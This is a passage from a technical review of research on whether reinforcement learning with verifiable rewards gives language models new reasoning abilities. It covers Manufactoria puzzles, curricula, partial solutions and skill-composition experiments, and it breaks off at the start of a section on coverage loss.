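Partial credit did give the model a better starting point. After the switch back to the all-or-nothing reward, the partly trained model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the test puzzles, so it had not just memorised programs for the training set.

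Two additions made the jump come earlier. One stored successful programs and put them back into later groups for the same puzzle, although the model then took longer to reach a high score. The other also showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing, which made training less stable. The jump also appeared with the larger Nemotron-14B on HAS and with the 4-billion-parameter model on another Manufactoria family, where performance collapsed as training continued.

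### Why a jump need not be a discovery

Sun and colleagues interpret the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, and they call it grokking. The term describes a model that memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The resemblance is loose, because in DELTA the model took a long time to solve even the training puzzles.

Plain reweighting would produce a similar curve, however. Consider a problem with one correct response, of probability p, and one wrong response. Under REINFORCE in the simplest softmax setting, p grows at the rate

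2p²(1 − p)²

Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes about 34 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. Successes are so rare at first that the average update is tiny, and each gain makes the next one faster. The curve looks flat and then jumps, even though the model had some chance of producing the correct response from the start. The flat stretch in DELTA probably included some successes too. The model produced 768 programs per step, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give it a correct program to learn from about every 13 steps.

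In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a run needs before it starts improving rapidly. They used tiny language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, and trained them from scratch on nine million simulated games, which let them control how often each move appeared. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, the better choice is usually to switch tools.

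Before each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers used the base model to calculate how many groups of attempts should contain at least one win by switching. When this expected number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. At 10 the chance was about one in ten, and at 80 it was about nine in ten. The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when groups had 4 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 when groups had 256.

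When the pretraining games showed the switch in only one of 232 relevant decisions, none of 30 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, so results from the smaller budget alone would have wrongly suggested that reinforcement learning could not teach this move. The threshold of 35 comes from one artificial world and one training recipe, so it cannot be applied directly to Manufactoria. But the result suggests that DELTA's stalled run may have needed more attempts instead of a different reward.

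### Where DELTA's method fails

Partial credit did not work for every family. In PREPEND, the factory must put a given sequence at the beginning of the tape, but painters can add symbols only at the end. One solution is to paint a marker and the new sequence at the end, move the original symbols behind them one by one, and then remove the marker. On this family, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero.

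Sun and colleagues also tested how far learned skills carry over, using programs that predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of scene, including scenes with a rotating container, a moving container or gravity, with 1,000 basic problems of each kind. The starting model solved a few of these problems, so all-or-nothing reward worked without a warm-up. The success rate stayed flat for a long period, then jumped to about 70% near step 200.

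| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds of scene, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two kinds combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near zero |

The combined scenes are the most interesting result because the model had never trained on them and had solved almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that such combinations are easier in code than in mathematics, since a program can merge two working modules without a new idea. Experiments designed around combining skills test this explanation more directly. The model's failure on periodic paths suggests that it had extended what it practised but had not learned to find a new kind of solution.

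### Easier problems of the right kind

Partial credit requires a verifier that can grade incomplete work. Training on easier problems needs only a right-or-wrong check, but those problems must involve something the hard task requires. Sun and colleagues trained their model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally hard for other language models. After training on REGEX, in which the tape must match a repeating pattern, the model mastered HAS almost completely. Its success rate on HAS stayed low when the intermediate family was COMPR, in which the factory reads the colours as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. Both REGEX and HAS involve following a pattern along the tape, so similarity of method seems to have mattered more than difficulty.

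Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same pattern in a simpler task. Each graph had ten branches from a centre, each ten nodes long, and the model had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed a tenth of the time. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded during training, so it evidently could not even trace a branch reliably.

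Prakash and Buvanesh tried a variant of GRPO, two methods that reward individual steps, and one that encourages varied answers. None of the four earned any reward on this task, although all worked on small graphs that the model could already solve about 20% of the time. The step-based methods failed because they score a step by completing the response several times from that point, and every completion was wrong. Using a stronger model for the completions gave the steps informative scores at least half the time, but the trained model still learned nothing and often ended up repeating the same characters.

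Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, worked without any change to the algorithm. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop. When their branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Mixing all three easy kinds with the hard one also worked, so the researchers did not have to know in advance which kind would help.

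Prakash and Buvanesh also mention that a model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. It had never received a reward on a large graph, so the ability must have come from practice on the small ones. The theory allows for this kind of indirect improvement, in which training on some problems changes weights that the model also uses on others.

For mathematics, *Question Begets Question* (2026) supports starting from problems the current model solves often but not reliably. Its curriculum generates new problems from these, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-try accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 AIME from 5.6% to 16.5%. Accuracy reached only 11.4% when the new problems were generated from the model's hardest failures. These gains in average accuracy do not by themselves show that the model solved any problem it had always failed.

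### Starting from part of a solution

A trainer can also show the model the beginning of a solution and let it find the rest. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this with competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, even with room for very long answers. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. They then trained the model on every problem both with and without its opening, in equal numbers. The model learned only from its own continuations, not by imitating the human text.

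The table shows results on the hard training problems, without any opening in the prompt.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| RL on the hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL on the hard problems, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| RL on the hard problems and 256 easier ones | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| RL on the hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
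| RL on the hard problems, with openings, and 1,000 easier ones | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The openings clearly helped, especially at pass@16. Some of the improvement may come from remembering answers the model once reached by luck, because it trained on these same problems. But scores on unseen problems also rose. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, pass@16 was 53.0% for the starting model, 63.8% after ordinary RL on the hard problems, and 67.5% after RL with openings.

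Qu and colleagues tried three changes to RL training that gave the model no outside help, but none made more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary RL did. They rewarded less predictable output, loosened the clipping limit, and rewarded the model when any attempt in a group succeeded instead of rewarding average success. The first two changes made the output increasingly random, and the third slowed learning.

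Adding easier problems also hurt, which seems to contradict the graph experiments. The results probably differ because the graph problems were more closely related. When Qu and colleagues trained on just one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up progress on the hard one, while an unrelated one of similar difficulty slowed it considerably. Most competition problems have less in common than a small graph and a large one do, so updates improve performance on the problems that already earn rewards and may push the model away from what the others need.

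Qu and colleagues also studied how training with openings carries over to problems without them. They suspected that the model revisits the opening's steps as it reasons, and so learns to produce similar steps itself. When they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening, it solved more problems with openings but did worse on the same problems without them, as this explanation predicts.

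The opening of a response can also come from a weaker model. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. In 20% of cases, they began the response with text from a weaker model of 1 or 2 billion parameters. They cut this text off where the larger model's uncertainty about the next words fell most sharply, to keep the part unfamiliar to the larger model and leave that model most of the reasoning. They report higher pass@k across six benchmarks than with ordinary GRPO, by a margin that grew with k.

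The weaker model cannot have supplied many solutions that the larger one was unable to produce, so the benefit probably comes from variety. But a growing lead over ordinary GRPO at large k does not necessarily mean expanded coverage, because a method that only prevented GRPO's loss of coverage would show the same lead. Shen and colleagues also did not select problems that the starting model had failed, so their experiment is better evidence about preserving coverage than about creating it.

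### A curriculum with a teacher

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Cai's team sampled each model up to 256 times per training problem and sorted the problems by how many tries the first success took. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the current model could solve. The team trained the current model to imitate these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a wider set of problems. They repeated the cycle three times.

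The next table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed 538 problems, counted separately for each model, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The published totals imply that the trained models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. In the ProRL comparison, by contrast, losses outnumbered gains.

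These gains probably do not all reflect new reasoning. In Cai and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to grade solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try and only 15% of MATH500. Scores this low suggest that many responses were cut off at the length limit, which Cai and colleagues do not state, or gave the answer in a form the checker did not recognize. If so, training could raise pass@256 by teaching the model to finish within the limit and format its answers correctly. The counts of unsolved problems also do not always match the benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, not the 86 listed.

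Even if the gains are real, the study does not show how much of them came from reinforcement learning, because it has no comparison with imitation alone. Imitating a stronger model is already known to expand coverage. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) separates the two contributions on 200 held-out tasks that a small model had failed even with a teacher's corrections. Imitation accounted for most of the gain, but reinforcement learning added to it. In mathematics, imitation raised accuracy from 0% to 17.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.3%. On search tasks, accuracy was 20.4% after imitation and 26.3% after reinforcement learning.

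### Were these tasks ever out of reach?

Failing a problem 128 times does not show that a model lacks the ability to solve it. In *POPE*, the starting model had failed every chosen problem 128 times, yet when Qu and colleagues tested it again, it solved them about once in 175 tries. A model with that success rate on a problem has a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Ordinary RL, without any openings, then raised average accuracy on these problems to 13.6%, so at least some of them had been within the starting model's reach. Smaller samples are even less reliable, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) warns against treating problems with no success in eight rollouts as truly unsolved.

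Choosing problems by their results can also make the trained model look better than it is. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) identifies eight problems that one method solved within 16 tries and two other models did not. That method's accuracy on them was 9.4% in the original samples but only 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 samples. The same caution applies to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which identifies 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in a run of four million generations. A guided form of self-play eventually solved close to 10% of them. A second run of the ordinary method would probably have solved some too, so the 10% overstates the difference between the methods.

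DELTA's result is harder to attribute to abilities the starting model already had, because that model failed across a whole family of similar puzzles. If its 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles all failed, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. After training, it solved nearly every puzzle on the first try. However, an example in the paper's appendix gives sceptics some support. The starting model had already produced a finite-state machine with the right sequence of states for detecting blue, red, red, red. Its program omitted the labels that specify what kind of machine each part is, and it stopped at the first wrong colour instead of restarting the search. The trained model fixed both mistakes. In this case at least, training completed a design the starting model could already produce, which is a real gain in ability but less than inventing a new strategy.

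The other reply is that the successful methods add information that plain RLVR lacks, which is a fairer point about some methods than others. Worked solutions from a teacher and openings written by people show the model part of what it has to find. Partial credit shows how close a failed program came, but doesn't show any part of a correct one. Easier graphs add only more problems of the ordinary kind, with the same right-or-wrong reward, although someone had to supply graphs from which the model could learn the right habit.

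The evidence therefore supports only a narrow sceptical claim. If every problem in a run is so hard that the model never samples a success, a right-or-wrong reward teaches it nothing, and the changes of algorithm tested so far do not help. The wider claim, that RLVR cannot lead a model to solve tasks it fails at any practical sampling budget, fits poorly with the graph experiments, in which training with ordinary rewards on small graphs was enough for the model to solve large ones. The Manufactoria result still needs a fairer comparison with the starting model. The DELTA run produced about 420,000 programs before its success rate jumped. Sampling the same number from the starting model would allow about 4,200 attempts at each test puzzle, enough to show whether it could already write correct programs at a rate of roughly one in a thousand.

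## Synthetic experiments on combining skills and on what pretraining contained

A model can fail a long problem even if it can do every part, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a solution takes 20 steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight tries.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this the multiplicative barrier and argue that it explains how RLVR can create new abilities by improving old ones. A model earns frequent rewards on short tasks, so training makes it better at them. It can then solve longer tasks built from the same steps, even if it never practised them. On this account, training only reweights what the model already does on single steps, but this expands the set of whole problems it can solve.

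The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that any mistake ruins the answer. Neither is quite true of a reasoning model, which may make several errors from one misreading or catch an error later. The calculation also assumes that the model already knows which steps to take and in what order, and much of the disagreement among experiments is about this assumption.

### Practising single steps

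To test the idea, Wang and colleagues built four unfamiliar systems of calculation. In one, the model adds distances written in base 7 with letters for digits. In another, it joins sequences of knitting instructions in which neighbouring opposites cancel. They trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 GRPO steps, only on problems with one operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations.

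Some of the test problems had gone unsolved in all 128 of a model's tries before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Accuracy also fell with the number of operations roughly as the multiplication predicts. The correlation between a model's accuracy on whole problems and the product of its accuracies on the separate steps ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

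A rise from no successes in 128 tries to 60% is too large to be sampling error. It is less clear that the models could already do the single operations. The average training reward started near zero, so some of the models were either very poor at single operations or gave their answers in the wrong form. Part of the gain may have come from learning the task's rules or format. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

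### Teaching a model to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated learning the steps from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 small functions that transform a string and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, which deletes repeated neighbouring letters. The task is to predict a function's output without running any code.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model samples many answers and then learns to imitate only its own correct ones. The model could see each function's code while writing these answers, but the team removed the code from the prompts before fine-tuning, so the model had to remember what each function name meant. In the second stage, the team trained the model on problems that applied one function to the output of another, such as func_2(func_16(x)). These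 problems used only some of the 25 functions, and the team kept the others for testing.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by RL on pairs had no training on combining the functions in this test or on nesting three functions together. Its accuracy on four nested functions rose from 1% to about 15%.

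The first row does not fit the multiplicative account. After RL on single functions, the model predicted single outputs correctly about 90% of the time. If combining functions took no further skill, it should have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function ones. Its actual scores were far lower, so it lacked something beyond the ability to apply each function reliably.

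The errors suggest that the model had lacked the ability to handle nested functions. Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the responses to three-function problems. Before RL on pairs of functions, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the nesting altogether, for example by analysing only one of the functions. After RL, these errors disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were wrong predictions for a single function.

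The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. It solved 35% after RL on nested string functions, with no RL on Countdown. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown skills failed completely, so practice at combining skills helped only when the model already had the basic skills for the new task.

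On easy problems, with one or two functions, the trained model's pass@k lead over the starting model shrank as the number of samples grew, as it did in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. On hard problems, with five functions, the lead grew from about 4 percentage points at one sample to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues infer that earlier studies found no new abilities partly because they used problems that the base model could already solve with enough tries.

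One objection is that the starting model was artificially bad at nesting. Llama's pretraining code must have included many nested function calls, but the first stage of the experiment fine-tuned the model only on single functions. RL may have restored an ability that this fine-tuning had suppressed. One could check this by giving the original Llama the function definitions in its prompt and testing it on nested calls.

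### Does the model need to see some combinations first?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that RL could extend a model's ability to combine skills but not create it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an arithmetic of 11 numbers with made-up names, then used RL on chains of three to five small problems, where later problems depended on earlier answers. RL substantially improved performance on these chains when the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, but not when it had included only separate problems, even though the model could solve each kind of problem separately.

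The conflict with Yuan's result may arise because the two teams started RL on problems of different lengths. Yuan's team trained on pairs, which the starting model must have solved occasionally for GRPO to learn from them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more. With only 11 possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time, so much of the reward may have gone to lucky guesses. An RL run that started with two-part chains would show whether the model needed worked examples of combining.

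### Practice on parts and practice on wholes

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether training a model on single operations is enough to improve it on longer tasks. If so, developers could train on small exercises that are easy to check. The tasks used data structures, which programmers use to store information. An atomic task requires one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. A compound task requires several in a row, and only the final state is checked. The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each kind of task for the same number of training steps, using small inputs, and tested them on inputs up to several times as large.

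Training on atomic tasks did not reliably improve compound ones, but training on compound tasks improved both. How much the atomic training helped depended on how the steps fitted together:

| Structure of the compound task | Effect of atomic training on it |
|---|---|
| Repeated insertions | Marginal gain |
| Insertions mixed with deletions | Little or no gain |
| Separate branches that the model must later merge | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero on larger inputs |

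In the branching tasks, all the models could already do the single steps almost perfectly, so atomic training had almost nothing to improve. Compound training helped substantially, though accuracy still fell sharply as the inputs grew. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, showed the same asymmetry on mixed insertions and deletions. So did a small pilot in which Qwen had to call software tools, either once or several times per request. Giving both kinds of training the same number of steps slightly favours compound training, because each compound problem lets the model practise several operations.

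He and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain the asymmetry. The chance of failing a compound task is at most C × ε, where ε is the error rate on the atomic exercises and C depends on how well those exercises cover the situations that arise partway through a longer task. With 10 steps and perfectly matched exercises, C is 10, so an error rate of 2% means a failure rate of at most 20%. If some situation is five times rarer in the exercises than in the longer tasks, C rises to 50 and the bound reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing. A half-finished list after several deletions may be such a situation.

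*OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that, in mathematics, RL on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that never rewarded the model for combining skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which presents a theory of how RL extracts reusable steps from longer solutions, also found that training on compound problems can generalise better than training on isolated steps.

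Wang's positive result is compatible with these failures. The test problems repeated one kind of operation at most five times, and many of the models were initially poor at it. Improving single steps helps most when the model's errors occur in those steps. Some tasks also make skills easy to combine. In DELTA, a model trained on separate kinds of bouncing-ball scenes could write programs for scenes that mixed them.

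### The shape of a solution

Most of these experiments measure difficulty by the number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) asked whether the arrangement of the steps also matters. They used Countdown because every solution has a clear structure. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A × B × C + D, which solutions to other puzzles can share.

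The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles produces far too many simple ones. A random generator can build A + B + C + D in 120 ways, but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Park and colleagues therefore picked the pattern first and then looked for numbers to fit it. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on three- and four-number puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@32 of 75% on five-number puzzles and 45% on six-number puzzles.

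A model might solve longer puzzles just by repeating patterns it had practiced, so the team also removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use them anyway. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the sampling used in training. RL on other patterns had taught the model when to use the withheld ones.

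The models had most trouble with patterns whose complicated part comes last. Among four-number solutions that end in a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when the numbers were split evenly, as in (A + B)/(C + D). Its accuracy was 77% when the dividend contained three numbers and 61% when the divisor did. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to choose division before computing the divisor. Larger models had less trouble with this, and the gap between the two uneven patterns shrank to three percentage points at 7 billion parameters.

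Park and colleagues looked for the same preference in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. In its fine-tuning data, 35% of the proofs that split into two parts had the heavier part second. After RL, the share in the model's own proofs on the same problems was 29%. The model from just before RL was not available, so some of this shift may have happened during fine-tuning.

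The team declines to say whether RL created these skills or recovered ones learned in pretraining, and considers pass@k too coarse a measure to settle the question. Their experiment can't rule out either possibility because Qwen's pretraining data are not public and may well have included Countdown puzzles.

### Models whose pretraining is fully known

Researchers can remove that doubt by pretraining a model themselves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with models of 100 million parameters. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the sampling comparisons.)

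A program generated all the training data. It drew a graph with arrows showing which quantities depend on which others, then turned the graph into a word problem about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. Because the program had the graph, it could also check every step of a model's solution. A solution counted as correct only if all the steps and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses could not raise pass@k.

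The base model learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could then solve nearly all such problems within 128 tries and some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. The team ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured what changed:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the model had trained on.
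- On problems with 11 to 20 operations, training on the range from 11 to 14 always raised pass@128, by up to 42%.
- The gains vanished when the training problems were too familiar or too far beyond the pretraining range.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds abilities only under two conditions: pretraining must have left room for improvement, and the training problems must lie at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The hardest test problems, which had 15 to 20 operations, illustrate the second condition. The base model almost never solved them, and the successful run never trained on them, but the model learned to solve them by practicing on slightly easier problems.

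The team believes this reconciles the two sides of the dispute, since Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code that pretraining had covered heavily, while the studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar tasks. This plausibly explains why pass@k often fails to rise, but not why it often falls, because Zhang's models kept their coverage on familiar problems.

A second experiment varied what pretraining contained. The base model saw problems of all lengths in one setting, such as the zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, and few or none of those. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not teach the model to solve long problems there. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, though it had seen only two-operation problems in that setting before RL.

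The team also compared RL with mid-training, which continues ordinary next-token training on data closer to the target task. With the same total computation, a mixture of the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mixtures with more RL did best on these problems, while mixtures with more mid-training did best on problems just beyond the pretraining range.

### Choosing among known strategies

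Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtained similar control with fewer resources by choosing what their models learned in fine-tuning. Some of their arithmetic problems give a starting number and a list of operations to apply to it, and others give the result and require finding the starting number. A model can reason forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the result, which suits the second. The team taught one model only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning and a third a random mix of the two, using problems with 2 to 5 operations. They then applied RL and tested every model on problems with 6 to 9 operations.

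| Taught strategy | Starting number | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Known | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Unknown | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Known | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Unknown | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Known | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Unknown | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

RL on harder problems made the backward model excellent on problems suited to backward reasoning, but RL on problems like those in its fine-tuning data did not help. Zhang's team found much the same. The model that knew both strategies learned to choose the suitable one within about 40 steps. But each single-strategy model's score on problems its strategy did not suit stayed close to the 9% expected from guessing, so RL had not led it to discover the other strategy.

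### Watching shortcuts form

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could classify every step a model took. The task uses an alphabet of 20 letters and a list of rules that each replace one letter with a short string. If a rule turns b into fe, the model may expand b into fe or contract fe back into b. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of these steps. They then trained it with RL on long strings, each grown from a single letter, and rewarded it for contracting each string back to that letter.

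A limit of 256 tokens per response made the task hard. At difficulty 1, a solution using the ordinary rules fits within the limit. Each higher level adds one step to that solution, so from difficulty 2 onwards the model has to find a shorter route. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to 5.

| Difficulty | Base model, pass@64 | Base model, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
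| 2 | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Each level had only 16 test problems, but the base model made more than 32,000 attempts at the top two levels and failed every time, so its average success rate there was below about one in 10,000. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries.

At first, most steps in the model's successful solutions were ordinary contractions. From around iteration 5,000, it increasingly used what the researchers call macros, which perform several contractions in one step. For instance, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, a macro turns bae directly into a. By iteration 12,500, macros had become more common than ordinary contractions. Steps that carried out two unrelated contractions at once appeared later. The model kept finding new macros, but by the end it mostly reused earlier ones.

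The reward checked only the format and the final letter, not whether these shortcuts were valid, so a model could also earn it by inventing a false rule. RL and rejection fine-tuning used the same problems, the same reward and four samples per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, while RL continued to improve, especially on the harder problems. The rejection fine-tuned model used plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules.

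The difference probably comes from how each method treats failures. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a false rule appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and teaches the model to imitate both successes, including the false rule. GRPO makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, so the rule becomes less likely because it appears in more failures than successes. Wen and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning.

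The pretraining data also mattered. When contractions were rare in the pretraining chains, RL never reliably produced macros. Making contractions more common but scattering them, so that one seldom followed another, barely helped. The model needed to have seen several contractions in a row, which is what macros are built from, although no macros appeared in the data.

With a higher token limit, the base model might have solved more of these puzzles by ordinary contractions. The experiment therefore shows that RL built compact procedures that the base model almost never produced, but it does not show that the base model could not solve the puzzles.

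Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on simplifying logical circuits, using Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times as large. They replaced the operations' names with arbitrary symbols and fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 tries. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 tries at four increasing levels of difficulty, each with 40 circuits. Every step in its correct solutions was valid.

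The shortcuts worked with new variable names, so the model had not memorised particular strings. In 7 out of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, though this shortcut closely resembled two that training did require. The model did not find a different kind of simplification, which reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

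### Is a new combination a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues count a combination as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. They point out that people also learn complex skills by combining simpler ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their macros to lemmas and standard manoeuvres in mathematics, which save people from repeating long derivations. If a new ability could not contain familiar parts, almost nothing that people discover would qualify, since even an original proof consists of accepted steps.

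Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead describe similar evidence as refinement, because in their experiments RL selected and strengthened patterns that a model already had but never produced a new kind of pattern. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability but concede that RLVR may add no new knowledge. The broad definition is also weak because almost any large improvement would qualify if any useful combination counts, since every program is a combination of basic instructions and every text is a combination of known tokens.

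A more informative test is whether the model can use the combination beyond the cases it trained on. Yuan's model combined functions that it had never combined in training, Park's used patterns withheld from training, and Qwen applied its circuit shortcuts to new variables. These are general procedures, and the starting models rarely or never produced correct results with them at the budgets tested. This counts as expansion in the terms of the wider dispute, even if it involves no new elementary step.

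The same experiments give little evidence that RL teaches a component skill the model lacks. Zhang's models could not transfer to a setting absent from pretraining, and the forward-only model did not discover backward reasoning. He and colleagues found only modest gains on tasks that needed skills outside the training set. But these runs were fairly short, and the models were rewarded only for complete success, so longer runs or partial credit might work better.

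### From small models to large ones

Small synthetic experiments let researchers change one part of pretraining and observe the effect, which nobody can do with a commercial model. Some of the findings recur at larger scale. Macros appeared in both a tiny model and Qwen3-4B, and compound training beat atomic training in three families of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The numbers are less likely to carry over to large models. Zhang's 1% threshold corresponds to roughly 100 million tokens of a 10-billion-token training set. If the threshold depends on the number of examples, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need a share of only 0.001%. If it depends on the proportion, the same corpus would need 100 billion tokens on every such topic. The experiment varied only the share within a corpus of fixed size, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

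Large models have also had far more practice at combining skills. Code, proofs and worked solutions are full of nested procedures, so a frontier model is unlikely to make the mistake Yuan's starting model made of overlooking that one function sits inside another. RL may therefore have less to add on ordinary problems, and the problems at the limit of the model's ability are much harder. Few real problems come with a list of the skills they require. In the synthetic tasks, the researchers knew that the model had every skill the solution required, but for an unsolved problem in mathematics, nobody knows in advance whether the solution combines familiar steps or needs one that the model has never learned.

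## Studies of how coverage is lost during training

Zhang and colleagues' small models learned to solve longer problems without forgetting how to solve familiar ones. Larger models trained on competition mathematics usually lose the ability to solve some problems they could solve before. Comparing a model before and after training can't show when or why this happened, so several teams have examined checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

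### Most of the loss comes late

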